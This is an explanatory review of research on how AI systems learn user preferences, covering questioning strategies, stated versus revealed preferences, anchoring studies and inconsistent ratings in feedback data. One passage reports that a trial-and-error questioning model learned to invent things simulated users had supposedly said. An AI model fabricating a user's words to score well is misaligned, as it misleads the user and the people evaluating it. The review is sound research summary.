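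Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description. Those who wrote descriptions overestimated how much they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage at an average of 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

Li and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4's questions had changed people's preferences. But they compared the answers of whole groups, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

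GATE let GPT-4 choose the questions without calculating information gain. When Handa and colleagues tested open questions of this kind, one user complained that the chatbot kept asking the same thing, and another felt it had its own "agenda". In their alternative, OPEN, GPT-4 lists the features that might matter, a statistical model tracks their weights and selects the most informative choice to present, and GPT-4 puts that choice into ordinary language. In a test with about 40 people per version, OPEN predicted choices between news articles better than the versions that relied on GPT-4 alone.

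More recent systems also learn from other users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, which first learns which preferences tend to occur together across a population. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so one answer can help predict several preferences. With five questions per user, CAPE's responses scored 80.8% for agreement with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error.

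That test used simulated users, which can hide failures. When Bose and colleagues made these users more talkative, the trial-and-error model learned to invent things the users had supposedly said earlier, and the users responded as if they had said them.

### How well models uncover hidden preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find out what users hadn't told them. A simulated user asked for advice and had one to three hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, one at a time, and gave a full answer after each reply. It succeeded as soon as another model judged that an answer respected every preference.

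| Topic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one preference | Claude 3.5 Haiku, three preferences | GPT-4o mini, one preference | GPT-4o mini, three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 100% | 90% | 100% | 93% |
| Personal finance | 87% | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Restaurants for travellers | 87% | 67% | 90% | 40% |
| Shopping | 60% | 50% | 63% | 27% |

The topic mattered at least as much as the model. Some failures came from asking narrow questions too early. When a user wanted restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, restaurant type and then dietary restrictions, which is how it learned about the spicy food. Qwen2.5-7B asked about Indian regions, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

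The most common errors came after the model had learned a preference, so asking better questions wouldn't fix them. The model contradicted or neglected the preference later in the conversation, or applied it only partly in its answer.

In a related task, summarizing texts, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 64–80%, depending on the type of text, to 98–100% when simulated users could comment on drafts as well as answer questions. Showing a user a draft recommendation may therefore reveal preferences that a question misses.

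These scores are rough. Each topic had only ten simulated users, the models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and the judge followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations. An assistant also had up to ten chances to produce an acceptable answer, while a real user might act on the first. As in the memory tests, an assistant could succeed by respecting a constraint without estimating a tradeoff.

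### When the assumptions about the user are wrong

Choosing questions by information gain depends on a model of how the user decides. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when that model is wrong. The paper compares active learning, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, with asking random questions. In both cases, simulated people made up to 50 choices between pairs of cases.

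Active learning based on information gain still beat random questions when the simulated people often chose the option they valued slightly less. But it had little or no advantage when their weights varied from one question to the next.

Active learning usually recovered from a lasting change of mind when there were five features to weigh. But when there were ten features and the change came after 20 or 30 questions, both versions of active learning often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen later questions based on answers that no longer applied.

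Real people answer inconsistently. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which participants repeatedly decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. On certain repeated questions, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, and the weights many participants gave to different factors shifted between daily sessions.

The advantage of active learning also shrank or vanished when the simulated people followed if-then rules, or considered something the model left out. The same could happen with the job offers if a user refuses to work more than 45 hours a week but doesn't mind any number below that. They would choose B over A at $75,000, at $70,000 and at $61,200, and an assistant that assumes a steady rate would conclude that an hour is worth more than $50 to them. It might then advise them to take a large pay cut to go from 44 hours to 38, even though they don't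 mind working 44. Asking "Is there anything that would rule out a job for you?" could reveal the limit straight away.

### What asking costs and what it protects

Every question takes time, and answers can get worse as the questions continue. Xu, Adams and colleagues cite evidence that people answer long surveys with less and less care. A badly chosen question can also leave the user worse off than no question. Bose and colleagues cite a test of leading models in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences produced a response that suited the user less than a generic one.

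People may also give answers that make them look good. A parent might say that no salary could make up for missing dinner with the children, then accept longer hours for higher pay. Asking about specific amounts makes it clearer what the parent would give up with each answer, but they can still pick the option they would like to be seen choosing.

Some questions are too hard. Matching requires a figure the user may never have thought about, and open questions require them to put their preferences into words, which *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found people struggle to do. A user who has no settled tradeoff can still name a salary if the assistant insists on one. If the assistant accepts "I don't know" as an answer, it is less likely to record a guess as a preference.

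Besides its accuracy, asking gives users some control over what the assistant learns about them. A user who hears "Would you give up $15,000 a year to work 12 fewer hours a week?" can see what the assistant is trying to learn. They can correct a wrong assumption, explain that the real issue is their manager, or decline to answer. Li and colleagues told participants they could skip questions that were too broad or uncomfortable. A user who mentions a cancelled dinner while asking for help with an apology has no similar chance to stop the assistant from inferring their attitude to work.

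That protection is weaker when a system uses answers to predict preferences it never asked about, as CAPE and VISTA do. Someone who answers a question about religion may not expect an assistant to infer their views on immigration. To give the user a real choice, the assistant has to say what it plans to infer from the answer. It also shouldn't infer much from a refusal, because both rich and poor users may prefer not to discuss money.

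## What people say compared with what they choose

A user can tell an assistant that free time matters more to them than money and still accept every overtime shift. What they say supports recommending offer B, which has shorter hours, but the shifts they accept support offer A. The assistant has to decide how much to trust each kind of evidence before advising them.

### A test with lotteries

*Should I State or Should I Show?*, by Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, directly compares what people say with what they choose. The researchers asked 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times. In a few of these choices one lottery was plainly better, but most meant weighing safer payments against larger, less likely ones. Participants then had to spend at least a minute writing a prompt that told an AI agent how to choose for them, and they could look back at their choices as they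 wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Cash bonuses could depend on their own choices or on an agent's, so they had a reason to choose carefully and write a useful prompt.

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each participant's new choices from different information.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
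| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Compared with knowing nothing about the user, the prompt gave an improvement of 6 percentage points and the choices gave an improvement of 9. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions. Easy questions revealed less because nearly everyone answered them the same way.

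The prompts Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, so a written description can convey these preferences. Participants struggled to write one, and their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. However, when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than the participants' own.

Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, the prompt did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage among people whose decisions departed from the standard theory of choice under risk. For example, someone might take a certain payment over an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger payment to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second decision differs only in that both chances are divided by four, so the theory predicts the same preference in both cases. To describe themselves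 fully, this person would have to explain how they treat certainty as well as how much risk they accept.

Participants also had to pick which agent would decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which isn't significantly better than chance. An assistant therefore can't expect users to know whether it should rely on what they say or on their past choices.

### How far lotteries resemble job offers

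Choosing between lotteries involves a tradeoff. Someone who takes a guaranteed $10 over a 50% chance of $25 gives up $2.50 on average for certainty.

But the lotteries were much simpler than a job offer. They involved only money, and participants could see every payment and its probability. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, while an assistant that uses a refused overtime shift to advise on a job has to generalize much further. A job also has more features to weigh. That probably makes preferences harder to put into words, but it makes choices harder to interpret too, as with the user who turned down overtime to avoid a manager.

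Ellis and Huang point out that what people say and what they choose may differ more when people overvalue immediate rewards or answer in ways that make them look good. Neither is likely when people choose between two lotteries, so the experiment is weak evidence about a parent who says family comes first but keeps working late.

### Stated priorities and ratings of AI answers

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes preferences about AI responses using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,396 people first rated how important certain qualities of a response were to them, such as being factual or creative. Each person then held about six conversations. At the start of each one, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven of the qualities and 29,347 scored answers.

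Answer length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey included no question about it. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on average. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with lower scores.

To see whether people rewarded the qualities they called important, the researchers chose a measurable stand-in for each. For being factual and informative, they counted numbers and capitalized words per 100 words. On average, participants who gave a quality higher priority didn't reliably give its stand-in more weight, but they tended to give higher scores to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. Some of the apparent gap between what people said and how they rated may therefore come from crude measurement.

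Participants' specific requests predicted how much weight they gave length, but their rankings of the seven qualities didn't. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they scored later ones. By the same logic, an assistant can probably learn more about how a user would judge a job offer from "I want to be home by six" than from "family comes first".

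Past ratings didn't help much either. A model based on everyone's scores predicted which of two answers a person would score higher with 65.8% accuracy. No kind of personal information raised this by more than 0.13 percentage points, while a more powerful model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they liked long answers, but Chen and colleagues found that six conversations were too few to estimate one person's taste well. An agent had learned something useful about a person from two well-chosen lottery questions, but about 20 scores from ordinary conversations barely improved the model's predictions.

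### The case for trusting choices

Models differ in how they handle conflicting evidence. Ellis and Huang gave agents both the prompt and the choices, and looked at cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The researchers suggest that differences in training explain the gap, but the figures don't show which source the models should have followed.

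Economists have traditionally treated the preferences revealed in a person's choices as a measure of that person's welfare, as *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains. One reason to trust a choice is that it involves giving something up. A user who turns down five hours of overtime at $30 an hour gives up $150, but gives up nothing by saying "time matters more to me than money." The refusal also involves a specific price, which the statement doesn't.

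A person can also choose well without being able to explain why. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier. In one scenario, the options were a job paying $80,000 with reasonable hours and about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours. People usually gave the same answer to both questions, but some said they would choose the option they expected to make them less happy. Their expectations about purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status helped explain these choices.

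*The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, a UCLA Anderson Review article on this research, discusses whether such choices are mistakes or whether scientists have misread what people want. An assistant that asked only which job would make a user happier could overlook their wish for status or for money to support their family. The study shows that one kind of question can miss things people care about, but because its choices were hypothetical, it doesn't show that real choices are always a better guide.

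### What choices can hide

Choices depend on what is available. A user who works nights may never have been offered daytime work, so their choice may show only that they preferred night work to no work. Choices can also come from habit. Someone who has renewed the same insurance for ten years may never have compared it with another policy. Other choices rest on false beliefs and, as with the overtime refusals, an assistant can't tell from behaviour alone whether a choice reflects a false belief or a preference.

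People may also choose with the algorithm in mind. According to *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), users' behavior on a platform depends on their interests, their beliefs about how the platform works, and whether they are thinking ahead. Someone might skip a video they would enjoy to avoid a week of similar recommendations.

Temptation is harder to deal with because the person does keep choosing what tempts them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

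Their mathematical model applies this to online content. It treats a user as having an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, there is a probability q that the thoughtful side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive side, which then moves on to the next item whatever the thoughtful side wants. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content. While the thoughtful side is interested, each item is worth v on average. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. This gives:

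Average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra items they viewed on impulse, which take time without benefiting them. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Average items viewed | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
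| Interesting for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that sees the average session grow from 5 items to 10 can't tell from session length whether the user's benefit has doubled or halved. If it keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, sessions grow until the user gets nothing out of them. Beyond that point, the most active users decide on reflection that visiting isn't worthwhile, and they suddenly quit.

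Behaviour can be a misleading guide to what people value even when they aren't giving in to temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a long series of instructional videos that people watch to the end, although one short video would have been enough. An assistant could similarly misread a long conversation as a success, when the user may have sent ten messages because the first answer was poor.

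In the model, giving people what they spend time on works nearly as well as giving them what benefits them most if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. To check whether this holds, the researchers suggest asking users how satisfied they are and comparing their answers with session length.

In the model, the thoughtful side's preferences count as the person's real ones. This assumption is easy to accept when the choice is about a bowl of chips, but harder when someone plans to work every evening and keeps going out with friends instead. They may be giving in to temptation, or their plans may be too strict.

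### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far Twitter users' behaviour differs from what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One set was the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets. The other was the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

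Overall, they rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the other set. The algorithm also favoured tweets that expressed anger or hostility to the reader's political opponents. Twitter's experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

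The researchers then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user said they wanted. The new top ten contained less anger and less partisan content, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make feeds more one-sided, although users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the small pool had contained more of them.

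Some kinds of behaviour match people's stated values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated positively with their own stated values (0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted correlated negatively (−0.15). People's likes and reposts fitted their stated values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like.

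These comparisons of likes, reposts and replies come from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that replies cause the mismatch. Still, an assistant has reason to treat a considered choice, such as signing a contract, differently from a reaction during a heated argument.

### Predicting a choice and serving the person

An assistant can try either to predict what a user will choose or to recommend what the user would approve of after thinking it over. If a user accepts every overtime shift and regrets it, the best prediction is that they will accept the next one, but that doesn't mean the assistant should accept it for them.

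Economists who use people's choices only to predict behavior don't need to know whether people endorse those choices. *Preferences as fairness judgments* compares this use to a physics formula that can accurately predict the path of a falling leaf without implying anything about where the leaf ought to land. An assistant that gives advice also needs to know whether users endorse their choices.

The experiments so far measure success differently. Ellis and Huang scored their agents by whether they matched people's later choices, which favours an agent that learned from earlier choices. If a participant had mistakenly picked a plainly worse lottery and then repeated the mistake, an agent would have scored a point for copying it. Milli's team judged success by what people said they wanted to see, which favours a feed built from the same answers.

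*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) measured both clicks and people's later judgments in one experiment. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models to predict both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants received a recommendation based on their predicted actual preferences, one based on their predicted ideal preferences, or a random one. The main results come from the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of preference led to different recommendations.

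| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People clicked more on recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But recommendations based on their ideal preferences left them feeling better off, and they said they would pay more for those. A company that compared the two systems by counting clicks would have picked the one its users valued less.

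The evidence for endorsement is still limited. People may say an article on personal finance made them better off because they feel it should have. A rating given just after reading is a weaker test than reflective endorsement, which requires a person to learn how their preference arose. Reflective endorsement also matters in judging whether influence is manipulative.

Khambatta and colleagues trained both systems on what people said, so the distinction between predicting and endorsing is not the same as the one between choices and statements. A user who says, "I'll probably end up taking the Saturday shift again," is making a prediction, while someone who sets up a monthly transfer to savings so that they won't spend the money is expressing endorsement through a choice.

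Which evidence an assistant should trust therefore depends on its task. If it only has to guess which of two drafts a user will pick, past picks are a sensible basis, and a wrong guess does little harm. If it is recommending a job, it shouldn't let a record of accepted shifts outweigh the user's stated wish for free time until it knows why they accepted them. It could mention both the shifts and the wish, and ask why they differ. If the user replies that they were paying off a debt that is now cleared, the assistant has a reason to give the shifts less weight.

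## How asking a question can create the preference it measures

An assistant that asks a user why their words and choices differ may be asking about an underlying preference the user hasn't formed yet. People facing an unfamiliar decision often work out what they prefer while they answer, and a different question could have led them to a different answer. Psychologists call a preference formed this way a constructed preference.

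In his 1995 review of the evidence, Slovic argues that people form their preferences when they are asked about them, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs and careers. He illustrates this with a joke borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, in which a baseball umpire says of the pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Most economic theory assumes instead that preferences exist before anyone asks about them, even if people sometimes misreport them.

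### The highway-safety problem

The standard theory depends on procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference. Weighing works this way. A pan balance and a scale that weighs one stone at a time will agree on which of two stones is heavier. In a survey, a choice between two options resembles the pan balance, and a matching question resembles the scale.

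In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic compared the two methods using a problem about road deaths in Israel. Respondents were told that about 600 people died this way each year, and one group chose between two safety programmes.

| | Expected casualties a year | Cost a year | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million | 67% |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million | 33% |

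Programme X costs $43 million more than Y and saves 70 more lives, which comes to about $614,000 for each extra life. Two-thirds of the respondents therefore chose as if a life were worth at least that much.

Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Suppose someone wrote $40 million as the cost of X. This person would pay $28 million for the 70 extra lives, or $400,000 each, so at the real cost of $55 million they should prefer Y. The researchers worked out which programme each answer implied, and only 4% of the answers favoured X. Most people appeared willing to pay $614,000 to save a life when they chose between the programmes, but almost nobody did when they filled in a missing number, even though both methods measure the same exchange of money for lives.

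Psychologists call this the prominence effect: the more important consideration gets more weight in a choice than in matching. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found it in a variety of other problems. Their explanation is that people can settle a choice by picking whatever is better on the most important point, which is easier than working out a tradeoff and easier to defend afterwards. Someone who has to supply a number must work out the tradeoff. In an earlier experiment, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until the two were equally good. When they later had to choose between those options, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important quality rather than pick at random.

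The same could easily happen with the two job offers. Suppose the user says that offer B, with the shorter week, would be exactly as good as offer A if B paid $80,000. That answer implies that a free hour is worth about $17 to them, which puts the weight on free time at 0.40 and makes A the better job. If the assistant had instead shown the same user both offers, they might have picked B at $75,000 because family comes first. That choice would imply a value of at least $26 an hour and a weight of at least 0.50. The assistant would therefore recommend a different job depending on which question it asked.

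In a study that Slovic describes, participants chose between cleaner air and an upgraded computer, and also put a cash value on each. Of these participants, 41% chose the cleaner air but gave the computer the higher price. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people have nobler reasons for choosing clean air, while a computer brings prices to mind. Time with one's children and a higher salary probably differ in much the same way.

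### Preference reversals

The best-known failures of procedure invariance involve gambling. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of their experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using bets like these and 25-cent chips.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, wins 12 chips | 1 in 12, loses 24 chips | +9 chips |
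| Long shot | 2 in 12, wins 79 chips | 10 in 12, loses 5 chips | +9 chips |

Gamblers chose a safer bet and a long shot about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. This is a preference reversal, in which a person ranks the options one way when choosing and the other way when pricing.

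A person with such preferences can lose money without playing a bet. Suppose they value the long shot at $4 and the safer bet at $3, but would rather have the safer bet. A dealer sells them the long shot for $4, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $3. They have lost a dollar and hold neither bet, so the dealer can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that some participants who stuck to their answers would accept such trades.

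Later experiments suggested that the form of the answer is a cause of these reversals. A price is in dollars, so people setting one focus more on the dollars they could win. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass instead of money, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambles. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one. An assistant that asks users to answer in dollars may therefore overestimate how much they value pay.

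Economists saw reversals as a threat to their theory, since a person whose ranking depends on the question isn't maximizing anything. David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible flaws in the earlier work, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to rule them out. The reversals persisted, and did so again when other researchers raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of participants.

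### Do people discover their preferences with experience?

Plott later argued that people do have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. On this view, people answer an unfamiliar question clumsily at first, and experience with real consequences brings their choices into line with what they wanted all along. Slovic's review contains some support for this. Two sets of experiments finally eliminated preference reversals in markets where participants made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results, and were heavily penalized for inconsistency.

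This is a serious reply, and it probably holds for many everyday choices. Someone who has ordered lunch a thousand times knows what they like. But few people choose between job offers often enough to meet the reply's conditions. Those experiments also don't show which answer was the real one. A person who loses money whenever their answers conflict has a good reason to make them agree, but can change either answer to do so. To show that practice uncovers a preference, the researchers would have to show that people who start with different answers end up with the same one.

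### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In an experiment reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. Then they stated the most they would pay. The sales were real, and chance decided which answer counted.

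The number had nothing to do with the products, but it affected how much students would pay for them. The fifth of students with the lowest numbers would pay an average of $16 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the highest would pay $56. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They knew which of two similar products was worth more to them without knowing how much either was worth.

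Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. In their explanation, a person has a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. An offer of $25 falls within that range, so something irrelevant may determine whether the person accepts. Once the person has said yes, that answer becomes a precedent. The better wine must now be worth more than $25 too, and later answers are consistent with the first.

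The researchers then tested whether the effect would fade with experience. In one experiment, 132 participants heard an unpleasant noise. Some considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. They then set their own price for hearing it in each of nine rounds, with real payments. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, and the gap didn't close over the nine rounds. Both groups charged more for longer noises, as a person with settled preferences would.

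In another experiment, participants considered three payments in turn, either rising from 10 to 90 cents or falling from 90 to 10. The first payment they considered had the most lasting effect on how much they then asked for. Those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who started at 90 asked for 63, even though the group that started at 10 had seen the higher figure most recently.

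Bidding in a market didn't remove the effect of the starting figure. When groups of six to eight people bid against each other for the noise, bids converged within each group, but groups with different starting figures stayed apart. If practice had been uncovering an existing preference, the groups should have converged with each other too. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that a preference existed before the first question.

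The starting figure changed the price people put on the noise, but not how annoying they ranked it compared with missing a bus or finding a carton of spoiled milk. People seem to have lacked a rate of exchange between annoyance and money, which is the kind of thing an assistant needs to know. Ariely and colleagues speculate that wage earners don't have a good idea of what their time is worth either, and judge their pay mainly against what they earned before, but none of their experiments involved jobs.

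Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec later found, in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005), that a question can even decide whether people see something as a benefit or a burden. They asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if he paid them $2. All the students then learned that the reading would be free. Of those asked about paying, 35% wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid. In a further experiment, the figures were 49% and 9%, even though the students had heard a sample of the reading and could see that a digit of their social security number decided which question they got.

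An assistant can ask about the tradeoff between pay and free time in two ways. "How much pay would you give up for a shorter week?" presents free hours as something to buy. "How much extra would you need to work a longer week?" presents work as something the user deserves compensation for. A user with no settled view could form quite different ideas of how much they like their job, depending on which question they are asked.

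### How well the findings have held up

Other researchers have had mixed results when repeating the 2003 experiments. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the one with consumer products and found no effect. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka repeated the same experiment in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) and found a moderate effect. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020), Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof had 316 people roll a die to produce a price, decide whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then state their lowest selling price. The roll had almost no effect on the price they stated.

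| Study | Participants | Source of the number | Average price in the top fifth of numbers, as a multiple of the bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Social security number | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis | 78 | Computer | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first study | 116 | Social security number or a card | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 316 | Die | 1.07 |

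(The top three rows cover four comparable products, and the last covers wine. A value of 1 means no effect.)

Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and reported that it failed to replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the new result was too imprecise to count as a failure. People who started from 50 cents still asked for about 29% more than those who started from 10 cents. That is roughly half the original effect, and the data were compatible both with no effect and with one larger than the original. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low starting figure to pull them down.

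Independent tests also matter here because Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, present what they call evidence of fraud in a different study, a 2002 paper on procrastination that Ariely co-wrote.

*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, is the broadest summary, a meta-analysis of 53 studies. It reports an average correlation of about 0.27 between the starting number and the stated value, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the products in the 2003 experiment. A correlation of 0.27 means the starting number accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's answers. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference to the correlation.

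For an assistant, the average matters less than why some numbers influence people more than others. The correlation was about 0.42 when the number had some relevance to the product, such as a price that another person had paid, and 0.21 when it was random. Ioannidis and colleagues looked at a smaller set of studies, all with real payments, and found no effect when participants could see that the number was meaningless, but a sizable one otherwise. The two teams disagree partly over social security numbers. Li's team counts them as random, while Ioannidis and colleagues point out that up to a third of participants in one experiment had thought theirs was informative.

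On either reading, few people will change what they want because of a die roll. But if an assistant writes "for example, would you take $85,000?", the user can reasonably suppose that the figure reflects the market or the assistant's judgment of the offer. If it does, the user has learned something and should take it into account. If the assistant picked the figure only to make the question concrete, the user may still treat it as advice.

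### Answers with no opinion behind them

People also answer questions on which they have no view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question at different times gave close to random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for non-attitudes in the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that would score well. They divide the ratings into four types.

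| Type of response | What happened | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference and answered anyway | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person put a judgment together from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the task, or the task was faulty | Fix the task or screen the raters |
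| Genuine preference | The rating reflects the person's values or tastes | Use it |

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person gives the same answer at different times, to equivalent wordings, in a different order, and across items that involve the same value. These checks can miss differences in how raters interpret a word. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while rating different things.

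The earlier comparison of stated priorities and ratings used PRISM, a collection of scored conversations. In it, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced one day and evasive the next.

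These 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Some may not reflect non-attitudes at all, because PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side. The same plain greeting could have scored 100 beside three worse answers and 10 beside three better ones.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, shows why the problem might not average out. In it, 100 people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent raters also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. For 18.6% of requests, removing the least consistent people from small groups of raters,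 like those developers often use, changed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing those raters would produce a better model. It might not always, because stricter raters aren't necessarily right. The students whose social security numbers influenced what they would pay for keyboards would have passed several tests of consistency. A person who gives wildly different answers to the same question probably has no settled preference, but steady answers could come from a real preference or from sticking to an early answer.

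### Preferences that need an example or an explanation

A user may also be unable to answer because they know too little about the options. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking which depth they prefer is pointless until they know that it affects the terrain they can walk on safely.

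The CoPref model sorts a product's features by what a user needs before they can form a preference. For a search feature, such as price, a question is enough. For an experience feature, such as a neckline, the user needs to see examples. For a credence feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, they need an explanation. The model keeps a list of the features the user has a view on, and adds a feature when the assistant brings it up in a suitable way. At the end, the user judges the recommendations only by the features on that list.

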